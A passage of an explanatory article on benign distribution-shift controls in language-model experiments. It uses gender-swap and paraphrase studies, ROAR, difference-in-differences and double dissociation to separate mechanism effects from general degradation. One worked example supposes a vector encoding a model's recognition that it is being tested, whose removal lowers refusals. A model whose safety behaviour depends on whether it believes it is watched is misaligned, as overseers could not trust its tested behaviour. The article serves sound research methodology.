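# How benign distribution-shift controls separate a mechanism's effect from general capability loss

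## Why a change in performance does not identify its cause

A benign distribution-shift control is a comparison condition in experiments on machine-learning models, particularly large language models. To find out what drives a model's behaviour, researchers change something, such as the prompt, the model's internal activations or its training, and observe the result. But almost any change disturbs a model somewhat. A benign-shift control disturbs the model by a comparable amount without altering the suspected cause, so researchers can subtract its effect from the effect of the original change.

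Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, compared the effects of two kinds of edit to questions from MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice medical questions. They kept 919 vignettes (short patient descriptions) in which gender has no bearing on the diagnosis, and swapped every gender term, so that "he" became "she" and "male" became "female". An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (a small model trained on a larger one's output) changed its answer in 14.9% of the vignettes. The team also left gender as it was and had another language model reword one randomly chosen sentence in each vignette, altering about as many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) as the gender swap had. The answer changed in 14.1% of these reworded vignettes, so the 14.9% figure alone does not show gender bias. The gap is about seven vignettes out of 919. If the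 two edits were equally disruptive, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time (p = 0.272).

A 70-billion-parameter model, by contrast, changed its answers in 7.4% of vignettes after the gender swap and in 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.038). A finer measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to each answer, showed a difference in the same direction (p = 0.016). This is some evidence of a gender effect in the larger model, but the effect is closer to 1.4 percentage points than to the 7.4 that one would infer without the paraphrase. The smaller model's result does not prove that it ignores gender, because a gap of 0.8 points with a high p-value is compatible with either no effect or a small one. Showing that an effect is negligible requires an equivalence test.

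The gender swap in this experiment is the *intervention*, the deliberate change whose effect the team wants to measure. The *mechanism* is the specific cause the intervention should act on, in this case the model's sensitivity to the patient's gender. The *target outcome* is the measurement that the mechanism should change. Yang and colleagues used the *flip rate*, the share of items on which the answer differs between two conditions. Both the gender swap and the paraphrase also cause a *distribution shift*, because they give the model inputs unlike the originals and perhaps unlike most of its training data. *Generic degradation* is the performance a model loses under any disturbance of a given size, whatever its content. The paraphrase is the *benign-shift control*. It is benign because it should not change the right answer, but it can still considerably affect the model's answers, as the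 14.1% shows. Some of those flips may have gone from wrong to right, so the flip rate measures disturbance in general, of which degradation is one form.

### What an observed change contains

With these terms, the reasoning behind the control fits in two lines:

change under the intervention = mechanism effect + generic disturbance + sampling noise

change under the control = generic disturbance + sampling noise

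Subtracting the lower line from the upper one cancels the generic disturbance, provided that it is about as large in both conditions. The difference is the *specific effect*, an estimate of the mechanism's contribution.

Sampling noise also affects measured performance. Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers on two runs. The choice of vignettes adds more noise, as does the random starting point in experiments that involve training. Researchers can reduce all of this noise with more runs and more items, but they can't reduce generic disturbance this way because it is a stable response to the altered text. A thousand runs of the reworded vignette would estimate the effect of the rewording more precisely without making it smaller. Re-running the unchanged prompt is therefore too weak a comparison. In a separate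 experiment on medical triage, Yang and colleagues found 14 effects that exceeded sampling noise, but 12 of them did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of the difference.

The subtraction also assumes that the effects of wording and gender add, which is only roughly true for flip rates. Suppose that gender would flip 5% of answers independently of the wording. Some of those flips would fall on vignettes that the wording had already flipped, so the difference between the two arms would be about 4.3 points rather than 5. This error is tolerable, but it grows with the generic disturbance, and a control that flips half of all answers makes any other effect hard to observe.

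### Every edit is a compound treatment

A more precise edit cannot avoid this problem, because no edit to a text changes gender and nothing else. The statistical literature on causal inference explains why this matters through the idea of a compound treatment, which is one that people can carry out in many ways. *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (Hernán and VanderWeele, 2011) uses the example of preventing obesity. Diet, exercise and surgery can all do this, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on health, so a question about "the effect of preventing obesity" has no single answer until someone specifies the method.

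The same two statisticians gave the condition under which the method can be ignored. In *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (2011) they write Y<sub>j</sub>(a, k) for the outcome that individual j would have under treatment a in version k. *Treatment variation irrelevance*, a term that they credit to a 2009 paper by VanderWeele, holds when

Y<sub>j</sub>(a, k) = Y<sub>j</sub>(a, k′)

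for every individual, every treatment and every pair of versions k and k′ of that treatment. If a is an operation and k the surgeon, the condition requires that each patient would fare equally well whoever operated. Where surgeons differ in skill it fails.

For a prompt, j is the vignette, a is the patient's gender and k is the wording that conveys it. An experimenter can swap the pronouns, add a line that states the patient's gender, or change a first name. Each edit alters different tokens, and with them the text's length, syntax and word frequencies. Treatment variation irrelevance would require the model to give the same answer under all wordings that convey the same gender. The paraphrase condition tests this directly by holding gender fixed and varying the wording. In that condition, the smaller model's answer changed in about one vignette in seven, which is hard to reconcile with irrelevance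 even after allowing for sampling noise. Yang and colleagues add that anyone can list the tokens an edit changed, but the resulting shift in meaning remains undetermined because gender information is always conveyed through some particular wording.

VanderWeele and Hernán also point out that the version of a treatment may affect one outcome but not another. The same will hold for prompts. A rewording that does not change a model's arithmetic may still change its diagnoses, so researchers who find a paraphrase harmless on one task cannot assume it is harmless on another.

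When different versions of an intervention have different effects, an experimenter can narrow the intervention until the remaining versions agree, vary the wording systematically and show that the effect holds throughout, or estimate an average across versions and state what it means. A patient who cannot choose the surgeon has good reason to care about the average outcome across surgeons, and a hospital that deploys a language model has similar reason to care about the model's average performance across the notes its doctors write. Yang and colleagues take the third approach and ask whether the average effect of the gender swap exceeds that of a benign edit. They state that their tests concern the particular wordings used and do not isolate the effect of gender as such.

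An experimenter has to edit text to learn anything about how gender affects a model's diagnosis, and the edit will mix gender with the words that convey it. This problem remains even if a cause doesn't need a well-defined manipulation, as Judea Pearl argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*. He considers manipulations merely convenient ways to study nature, and counts sex as a cause because other variables, such as height, respond to it. On that view, "the effect of gender on the diagnosis" can be a meaningful quantity even if nobody can change gender in a prompt without changing words.

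### Placebos and negative controls

Medical researchers dealt with this problem long before language models existed. A patient who takes a pill may report feeling better because of the attention, the expectation or the ritual of treatment, so a trial gives the comparison group a pill that lacks the active ingredient but otherwise matches the real one. Yang and colleagues liken the paraphrase to a placebo. Political scientists and economists have borrowed the word for the "placebo test", which checks for an association that should be absent if the design is sound. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* notes that the term has no settled definition.

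Epidemiologists mostly study treatments they did not assign, so they look for controls in the data they have. Suppose people vaccinated against influenza die less often in winter than unvaccinated people. If they also die less often in summer, when little influenza circulates, then part of the winter difference is probably due to their being healthier to begin with. Summer deaths are a negative control in this example. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010) popularised the term in epidemiology with *Negative Controls*. They took the idea from laboratory scientists, who routinely repeat an experiment without its key ingredient.

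*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out the two conditions in Lipsitch's framework. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome it is used to check, and it must share the sources of bias that threaten the main comparison. Adapted to model experiments, these conditions require a benign-shift control to leave the mechanism unaffected and to cause the same kind and amount of disturbance as the intervention. The second requirement is easier to neglect. An extra space at the end of a prompt has nothing to do with gender, but if it barely disturbs the model, it is useless as a control for an edit that disturbs it more. The parallel with epidemiology is imperfect because bias there usually comes from outside the treatment, from the kind of people who get vaccinated, whereas in a prompt experiment the edit itself causes the generic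 disturbance. A paraphrase used as a control therefore changes the model's answers, though not through gender.

Epidemiologists use two kinds of negative control, exposures and outcomes, and both have counterparts here. The paraphrase corresponds to a negative control exposure. A *capability benchmark*, a test of general ability that the mechanism should not affect, corresponds to a negative control outcome. If an intervention aimed at gender bias also lowers arithmetic scores, it has affected something other than gender bias.

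Bots and colleagues also describe a second framework, due to Schuemie and colleagues, in which researchers use many negative controls (37 in one application, 67 in another). They treat the spread of the controls' apparent effects as an estimate of systematic error and judge the main result against that spread. The equivalent for prompts would be to use many benign edits instead of one paraphrase, which guards against an unlucky choice of wording.

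*Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that negative controls can mislead in both directions. An apparent effect in the control may come from a bias that does not affect the main comparison, and a null result may come from two biases that cancel out. Biases can also cancel out in tests of language models. A paraphrase that makes some vignettes clearer and others more obscure can leave average accuracy unchanged even though many individual answers change.

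### Remove and retrain

Computer-vision researchers met this problem when evaluating feature-importance methods, which score each pixel of an image by its contribution to a classifier's decision. A common test was to delete the highest-scoring pixels and see how far accuracy fell. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that images with a large share of their pixels blanked out come from a different distribution than the training images, and that accuracy might fall for that reason alone. Their alternative, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), replaces the top-scoring pixels with a fixed average value in both the training and test images. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, repeating this five times to average out training noise, before measuring accuracy.

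On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, a network classified 76.68% of clean test images correctly. When 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, were replaced, accuracy fell to 0.5% without retraining but only to 63.53% when the network was retrained on images altered the same way. Retraining therefore recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost. This doesn't exactly separate the effect of unfamiliar images from the effect of lost information, since a retrained network can learn to use leftover pixels that the original network never used. Still, the result without retraining would have led readers to conclude that replacing randomly chosen pixels destroyed nearly all the information in the images.

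Hooker and colleagues confirmed the point on artificial data with 16 input variables, only 4 of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative variables first, and removed variables in that order. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the bad ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75% of the variables were gone and the first informative one was removed. They also compared every importance method with two controls that don't depend on the network, a random ranking and a simple edge detector. The basic methods in common use did no better than the random ranking.

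ROAR is still widely used, but it has two known weaknesses. One is that it requires a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied it to eight methods at five levels of deletion with three repeats, which took 120 training runs, so the paper limited the test to CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) restricted its test in the same way for the same reason.

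The other weakness is that the ROAR score can improve without any new information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the importance maps before the deletion step, which cannot add such information. Blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another smoothing operation did so in 74. ROAD, a variant that other researchers had designed to reduce such confounds, had the same bias. The cause seems to be the shape of the deleted region. When half of each image in a set of bird photographs was removed, a retrained network reached 71% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28% if they formed a single random rectangle. Both patterns remove the same number of pixels, and neither contains information about the network. A control that matches an intervention only in the number of pixels or tokens may therefore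 cause a much larger or smaller disturbance.

Retraining a large language model from scratch for each edit to a prompt is rarely practical, and it would produce a different model from the one under study. Experimenters instead leave the edited prompt unfamiliar to the model and use a control to estimate how much that unfamiliarity affects performance.

### The three-arm design

The basic experiment tests a model on the same items under three conditions, with no modification, with the benign-shift control, and with the intervention. Researchers keep all other settings identical and record the target outcome and capability benchmark scores in each condition. Suppose a team believes that a certain vector in a model's activations represents recognition that it is being tested. The team removes that vector as the intervention, removes a random vector as the control, and counts how often the model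 refuses harmful requests.

| Arm | Refusals (target outcome) | Capability benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 80% | 70% |
| Control: random vector removed | 74% | 68% |
| Intervention: chosen vector removed | 55% | 67% |

Refusals fell by 25 points under the intervention and by 6 under the control, so the specific effect is a fall of 19 points. Subtracting the control's average from the intervention's (55 minus 74) gives the same answer without using the unmodified arm. The team still needs that arm to check whether the control disturbed the model at all, because subtracting a control that had no effect corrects for nothing. The arm is also needed to calculate flip rates, which compare each altered item with its original.

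The benchmark column shows whether the two disturbances did similar damage to the model's general ability. Here they did, with losses of 2 and 3 points. If the intervention arm had scored 50% on the benchmark, the intervention would have damaged the model far more than the random vector did, and an unknown part of the 19 points would be general degradation that the control missed. The MedQA experiment had all three arms but no separate capability benchmark. It guarded against unequal disturbances by matching the paraphrases to the gender swaps in token count.

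## Stating the claim and the rival explanations

Different causes can produce the same measurement, so a researcher who claims that an intervention works through mechanism M has to rule out the intervention's other effects as explanations. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will fail to renew. One of its inputs is how much each subscriber has been listening. These figures could drop because people are listening less, in which case more of them will soon leave. They could also drop with no change in anyone's intentions, because the step that matches subscribers to their listening records failed for some of them and filled in zeros.

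The team simulated both causes and then tried to estimate the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalises both missed departures and false alarms) without using the true outcomes. The estimation method called importance weighting assumes the mix of subscribers has changed, while optimal transport, as applied here, assumes only the recorded values have changed. The table gives the average error of each estimate.

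| What really changed | Assuming an unchanged score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Record matching failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held and did worse than no correction when it didn't. Leest and colleagues deal with this by logging each step of the data pipeline, including whether the matching succeeded for a given subscriber. An experimenter who edits a prompt has no comparable log, so the experimental design has to separate the possible causes.

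### A prediction that could fail

The team in the earlier example believes that a certain vector represents a model's recognition that it is being tested. It should predict that removing this vector will lower refusals more than removing a random vector of the same size, without lowering arithmetic accuracy any more than the random removal does. Predicting only that refusals will fall is too weak, because many kinds of damage might lower them. If removing the random vector lowers refusals just as much, the result is no evidence for the team's mechanism.

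It helps to predict where the effect should be absent. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B numbered facts about which points in a small network were connected, then asked whether the connection in a particular fact, such as Fact 1, was present. For each model, they calculated the average difference in activations between questions about Fact 2 and questions about Fact 1. They added this difference to the activations on Fact 1 questions and subtracted it on Fact 2 questions, leaving the written questions unchanged. If this edit switches the task, answers should change where the two facts differ and stay the same where they agree. Each model changed its answer on all 512 prompts where the facts differed and kept the correct answer on all 512 where they agreed. If the edit had merely confused the models, they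 would have made mistakes on both sets.

Some claims fail this kind of test. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares the errors of disrupted models with those of people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. Disrupting random units matched the patients' overall error pattern as well as disrupting the same number of units chosen by a localizer, a procedure for finding units with a particular function. The match therefore did not support a claim about the localizer's units in particular, although the comparison covered the patients only as a group.

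When Yang and colleagues repeated a study of racial bias in pain treatment, four of the five significant demographic effects had a counterpart under a benign edit. With the same method, they still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. In the occupation task, they also tested the direction of the change, which a flip rate cannot show. A claim of bias against women, for example, should predict which way the answers move as well as how many change.

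### What else the intervention changes

Each thing an intervention changes besides M provides a rival explanation. The table lists the common explanations and the type of control that rules out each one.

| Rival | How it could produce the result | Control that excludes it | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Answers vary between runs of the same prompt | Repeated runs of the unchanged prompt | Every effect of the edit itself |
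| Length | The edit lengthens the text or alters many tokens | A benign edit of the same length | Whether the two texts are equally unusual |
| Unfamiliar wording | The model handles unusual text less well | An equally unusual paraphrase that leaves M alone | Any other change in meaning |
| Activation size | Any vector that large would disturb the model | A random or shuffled vector of the same size | Whether the random direction matters as much to the model |
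| Training drift | Any further training would change behaviour | A placebo fine-tune: the same procedure and amount of data, without the claimed cause | Whether the two datasets change the weights equally |
| Lost ability | The model has become worse at everything | A different change that does equal damage to general performance | Whether the target task is unusually fragile |

*Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) provides a simple example for training drift. GPT-2 Small scored below chance on nine types of test in which it had to prefer a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. When the researchers made 1% of the training data synthetic sentences of the relevant type, most of the nine scores rose well above chance, though one did not improve. Any synthetic text might have helped, so they compared the result with a model whose extra 1% was random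 synthetic text.

As in the pixel-deletion experiments, a control for size may not control for damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), disabling the attention key weights in the first 13 layers of Gemma-3-1B cut its average response length from 27.4 to 2.9. Disabling the same number of weights at random left it at 27.3. The number of weights therefore does not explain the drop, but general capability loss still might, because disabling weights elsewhere might also have shortened the responses if it had damaged the model as badly.

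*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own results. Removing a core set of parameters made a model worse at predicting brain activity, but also drastically worse at predicting text. Even with a random control, the paper could not rule out general damage. It recommends removing parameters in graded amounts and comparing removals of different parameters that harm text prediction equally.

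Other researchers match their controls on different properties of the disturbance. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) uses random controls to account for both the number and position of the disrupted units, because damage to an early layer affects every later one. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards a chosen language, matches its controls on the model's output. One control changes the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how evenly they are spread) by the same amount as the steering does, and another moves those probabilities equally far from their original values. Each choice rules out a different rival explanation, so researchers have to decide which rivals are plausible before they choose a control.

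### The specific effect and the difference in differences

Write T for the score on the target task, with subscripts for the intervention and control arms. The specific effect is then T<sub>int</sub> − T<sub>ctrl</sub>. If the team also measures accuracy on a general task G, it can subtract the corresponding difference there:

D = (T<sub>int</sub> − T<sub>ctrl</sub>) − (G<sub>int</sub> − G<sub>ctrl</sub>)

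This is the *difference in differences*. It makes sense only when both outcomes are in the same units, for example when both are accuracies.

Suppose a team claims that certain attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) retrieve facts about geography. With random heads removed, the model scores 80% on geography and 78% on arithmetic. With the chosen heads removed, it scores 62% and 72%. Removing the chosen heads therefore lowers the geography score by 18 points more than removing random heads does, and the arithmetic score by 6 points more. D is −18 − (−6), or −12 points. Subtracting the arithmetic loss adjusts for general damage beyond what removing random heads causes.

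Mohapatra and Bassett made this kind of comparison. For each of three facts about the network, they altered the activations for that fact, for instance from "absent" to "present", and measured how far the edit pushed the model towards the corresponding answer. As controls, they shuffled the components of the same activation change and randomly flipped their signs, which preserves its size. They subtracted the controls' average effect from the edit's effect, then calculated how much larger the result was for a question that depended on the fact than for one that did not. The differences for the three facts were 13.1, 14.1 and 17.2 logits in Gemma and 36.5, 37.6 and 52.5 in Qwen. (A logit is a model's raw score for a token, and a one-logit difference between two answers multiplies the odds of one against the other by about 2.7.) The size of the activation change cannot account for these differences,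 and general sensitivity to the edit is an unlikely cause because the same edit had a much weaker effect when the question did not depend on the fact.

Economists use differences in differences to study policies, comparing the change in a region that adopts a policy with the change in one that does not. They have to assume *parallel trends*, meaning that without the policy both regions would have changed by the same amount. In the geography example, the assumption is that any general damage the control did not detect would lower both tasks' scores by the same number of points.

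D is also noisier than the specific effect because it combines the errors of four averages instead of two. If those errors are independent and similar in size, matching the specific effect's precision takes twice as many observations per average, or four times as many in total. This agrees with the rule of thumb in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?* that testing an interaction (a difference between differences) takes about four times as many observations as testing a simple effect. Running the same items in both arms reduces the noise. A significant loss on T and no significant loss on G do not show that T fell by more, though some teams report those two results instead of calculating D. *Long-term memory representations for audio-visual scenes* reports an effect in one experiment but not in another, and tests the difference between the two experiments directly.

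### The scale can reverse the answer

Suppose accuracy on an easy task is 95% under the control and 85% under the intervention, while accuracy on a hard task is 60% and 45%. The hard task has lost 15 percentage points and the easy one 10. But many statistical models of right and wrong answers use log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the accuracy:

| Task | Control | Intervention | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
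|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 85% | 10 | 2.94 − 1.73 = 1.21 |
| Hard | 60% | 45% | 15 | 0.41 − (−0.20) = 0.61 |

In log-odds, the easy task has lost twice as much as the hard task. If the hard task is the target, D is −5 points, which supports the claim that the intervention affects that task specifically, but +0.60 in log-odds, which counts against the claim. Both values come from the same answers by the same model.

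Psychologists have known for decades that the choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined an experiment in which recall fell faster over time in one condition than in another. He drew four possible curves relating memory quality to the probability of a correct response. Under two of them the memories also faded faster in that condition, under another they faded equally fast, and under the last they faded more slowly. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, revisited the problem with further examples from research on forgetting and ageing. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, include binary outcomes and scales with a floor or ceiling among the cases where this problem can arise. Benchmark accuracy is an average of binary outcomes and has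 both a floor and a ceiling.

The parallel trends assumption depends on scale for the same reason. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) notes that trends that are parallel in the original units will generally not be parallel in logarithms. In economics, randomly assigning people to groups largely removes this problem. That solution is unavailable here because geography and arithmetic questions are not random halves of one set.

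A team must therefore choose its scale before it sees the results, or it could pick the one that supports its claim. Percentage points are suitable if the team wants to know how many more mistakes users will encounter, and log-odds if it assumes that damage lowers an underlying ability by the same amount however difficult the item is. To help it choose, the team can run a pilot that applies the benign-shift control at several strengths, then check on which scale the two tasks decline in parallel. It can also report the result on other plausible scales, as *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* did when it tried several transformations of response time and reached the same conclusion with each.

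Choosing tasks with equal accuracy under the control avoids much of the problem. If both tasks score 80% under the control, and the intervention lowers one to 65% and the other to 72%, the first has lost more on any scale that rises with accuracy, though this may be because it is the more fragile task.

### Single and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists have long had to distinguish specific losses from general damage after brain injury. Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), traces their main method to Hans-Lukas Teuber, who suggested in 1955 that a large lesion might have a specific effect that depends on its location and a general one that depends on its size. His distinction resembles the division of an observed change into a mechanism effect and a generic disturbance.

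Teuber considered lesions of the temporal lobes that impair the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. This is a *single dissociation*, in which damage harms one task and spares another. It could mean that the temporal lobes serve vision, but it could also mean that the visual task is more vulnerable to damage. Karl Lashley's earlier experiments had shown how this might happen. Rats that lost more than 15% of their cortex, from any part of it, struggled with a complex maze, but they could still manage a simpler maze after losing as much as 50%. Removing 30% would therefore have impaired one skill and spared the other, although no region was responsible for complex mazes. The same doubt applies to a model that loses geography and keeps arithmetic, even if D is large.

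A *double dissociation* adds a second lesion with the opposite pattern. The patient HM could hold a string of digits in mind but could not form new long-term memories. KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. If HM had failed only because long-term memory was the harder task, KF should have failed at it too. The two cases persuaded many psychologists to give up the view that all information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory.

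The geography team could add an intervention that removes heads chosen for their role in arithmetic:

| Heads removed | Geography | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for geography | 62% | 72% |
| Chosen for arithmetic | 77% | 55% |

Removing the geography heads harms geography more than removing the arithmetic heads does, and removing the arithmetic heads harms arithmetic more than removing the geography heads does. A difference in overall damage cannot explain this, because the more damaging intervention would harm both tasks more. The pattern also holds under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* proves a general version: two measures that respond monotonically, and in the same direction, to a single source cannot doubly dissociate.

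The comparison has to run down the columns of the table. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) shows how comparing along the rows can mislead. In its example, two patients have lost 25% and 70% of the same mental resource. Performance on one task falls in proportion to the loss. Performance on another barely changes until about 30% of the resource has gone, then drops steeply. The mildly affected patient therefore does better on the second task than on the first, and the severely affected patient does better on the first. The patients differ only in the amount of damage, and the mildly affected one is better at both tasks, but their opposite patterns look like a double dissociation.

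Noise can also create a crossed pattern, so Bates and colleagues advise researchers to measure how strongly scores on two tasks are correlated before calling a gap between them unusual. If the correlation is strong, a patient with two very low scores may be typical, while one with moderate but mismatched scores is not. For a model, the team can remove many random sets of heads, record both accuracies each time, and check whether the result of removing the chosen heads falls outside the usual range.

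Refusal rates are also hard to interpret because general damage might raise or lower them. If nobody knows whether damage raises or lowers a measure, reversing the measure's scale turns a double dissociation into an ordinary association. Kadlec and van Rooij favour a stronger pattern called reversed association, in which two measures move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* argues that this pattern adds nothing once the direction of both measures is known, as it normally is for accuracy.

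The main objections are to inferring separate modules from a double dissociation. Davies describes a system in which two modules contribute to both of two tasks, but each task depends more heavily on a different module. Partially damaging each module in turn would produce a double dissociation even though neither module is dedicated to one task. Simulations support the objection. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* reports systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations typically would not reveal its modules. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* reproduces a published double dissociation with a memory model that has no separate verbal and spatial parts.

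Davies replies that a double dissociation is evidence favouring some explanations over others, not proof, so researchers still have to compare the explanations. The inference also assumes that damage removes components without adding new ones. That is plausible when a team disables heads and leaves the other weights unchanged, but less so after fine-tuning, which can give a model new ways of doing a task.

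These objections weaken a claim about modules more than a claim about an intervention. If the crossed pattern holds on new questions, the geography team can conclude that the two sets of heads contribute differently to the two tasks, but not yet that the model's knowledge of geography is located in the heads it removed.

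## Building a control from changed text

An experimenter who edits a prompt can also run the model on a control text. The control can be anything from the original prompt to a harmless paraphrase that changes as much of the prompt as the intervention does. The conclusion often depends on which control the experimenter picks.

### Reruns and irrelevant sentences

The weakest control is to run the unchanged prompt again. Yang and colleagues tried this on MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that other researchers built to test how medical models respond to edits that should not affect treatment. Each description comes with three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as laboratory tests. The four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain language such as "maybe" and "I think", or add expressive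 language such as "really" and exclamation marks. Yang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1.

For the rerun comparison, the team collected ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each edited one. If an edit makes no difference, those 20 answers are interchangeable, so the team shuffled them between the two conditions 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. The team tested four edits on three questions in two models, and the edit's effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations. Uncertain language had an effect above noise on every question in both models, and the gender swap did on two questions in the larger model. The effect also exceeded that of a paraphrase in only two combinations, both involving expressive language in the smaller model.

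The strictness of a rerun control also depends on how random the model's answers are. On the question about managing at home, the gender swap changed both models' answers by almost the same amount. The result was significant only for the 70-billion-parameter model, because sampling noise alone made its answers vary less than half as much as the other model's. A model set to always pick the most probable token would normally give the same answer on every rerun, so an edit that changed a single answer would exceed the noise.

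Adding an irrelevant sentence at least changes the prompt. Yang and colleagues put "A family member came with me to the appointment" in front of each patient description. They also wrote paraphrases that changed about as many tokens as each edit. The table shows how much more often each edit flipped the answer to the question about managing at home than the control did, in percentage points.

| Edit | Model | Excess over irrelevant sentence | Excess over matched paraphrase |
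|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swap | 8B | 2 | 0 |
| Gender swap | 70B | 1 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 8B | 12 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 70B | 8 | 0 |
| Expressive language | 8B | 26 | 17 |
| Expressive language | 70B | 10 | 2 |

Both models appear to react strongly to a patient's writing style when the control is an added irrelevant sentence, but most of that reaction disappears when the control is a paraphrase. The style edits are rewrites that typically amount to more than half the tokens in the original, while the control sentence adds nine words.

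The team's test for racial bias in pain treatment shows the same problem. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, changing the patient from white to Asian lowered the log-odds of offering treatment by 0.087 relative to the irrelevant-sentence control (p < 0.001), but by 0.004 relative to the matched paraphrase (p = 0.427).

A sentence that seems irrelevant may also turn out to matter. For example, a patient who brings a relative to an appointment may have help at home or may be too ill to come alone, and either would affect whether the patient can manage without a clinic.

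### Matching the length

An intervention that adds a lot of text needs a control that adds as much. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, applied this to few-shot prompting, which puts several worked examples before the question. The examples sometimes make a model less accurate, possibly because they push its internal representations away from the right answer. If so, models whose representations move further should benefit less from examples. But prompts with examples were five to eight times as long as prompts without them, and the extra length alone might move the representations.

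Ovcharov therefore replaced the examples with random text of the same length. The measure of movement was

shift = 1 − cos(h<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>)

where h<sub>0</sub> is the model's activation vector at the point where it gives its answer, without examples, and h<sub>1</sub> is the same vector with examples or random text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, so the shift is then zero. Subtracting the shift under random text from the shift under real examples leaves the part due to their content. In Llama 3.3 70B the examples produced a shift of 0.319 and random text one of 0.252, which leaves 0.067 for content. In IBM's Granite 8B the figures were 0.610 and 0.087, leaving 0.523. Judged by total shift, the examples affected Granite about twice as much as Llama. After the subtraction, they affected it nearly eight times as much.

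Across the ten models that gave usable answers to a news classification task, models with larger content shifts tended to gain more accuracy (rank correlation +0.65, p = 0.043). The distortion explanation predicted a negative correlation. The correlation with the total shift was already weakly positive, at +0.20, so the control did not reverse the sign. That figure appears to be an ordinary correlation, not a rank correlation. Ranking the ten models by the total shifts that Ovcharov published gives about +0.4, so the control seems to have strengthened a positive relationship. The evidence is thin. Without Granite, the +0.65 falls to +0.50, and on a second task, predicting the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases, the correlation was +0.59 (p = 0.074).

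Random text differs from worked examples in more than content. Its words are in no grammatical order and do not predict one another, so it may disturb a model more than ordinary prose of the same length. Subtracting its effect would then count some of the effect of this disorder as an effect of length, and so underestimate the effect of content. Ovcharov acknowledges this and suggests two closer controls: shuffled examples and examples with the wrong labels.

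Another way to separate length from content is to keep the examples in the prompt but prevent the model from using them. Ovcharov did this in Llama 3.3 70B by blocking the final token's attention to the examples, which preserved the prompt's length and the position of every word. Accuracy rose from 55.9% to 59.3%, slightly above the 58.3% the model scored without examples. Ovcharov concludes that the content of the examples was harming the model. However, the differences are small. Out of 204 questions, the model answered 114 correctly with the examples, 121 with attention to them blocked, and 119 without them, and the loss of five answers from adding the examples was not statistically significant.

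A neutral instruction is ordinary prose, so it avoids the strangeness of random text. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used one in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, a study of whether models infer relationships that the evidence does not support. In one task, a model read 26 statements about animals from one community and 13 about animals from another. Both communities had the same ratio of good deeds to bad, 18 to 8 and 9 to 4. The model then chose a teammate from one of them. Neither community was a better choice, but nine models picked the smaller one only 15% of the time on average, compared with 46% for human participants.

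The team then inserted a reminder to compare proportions and ignore totals. In three open models, this raised the share of choices for the smaller community by 8 to 22 percentage points. The reminder also made the prompt longer and gave the model one more instruction to follow, either of which might have changed its choice. As a control, Mai and colleagues wrote a placeholder of about the same length, asking the model to consider both groups and give a clear, properly formatted choice with a brief explanation.

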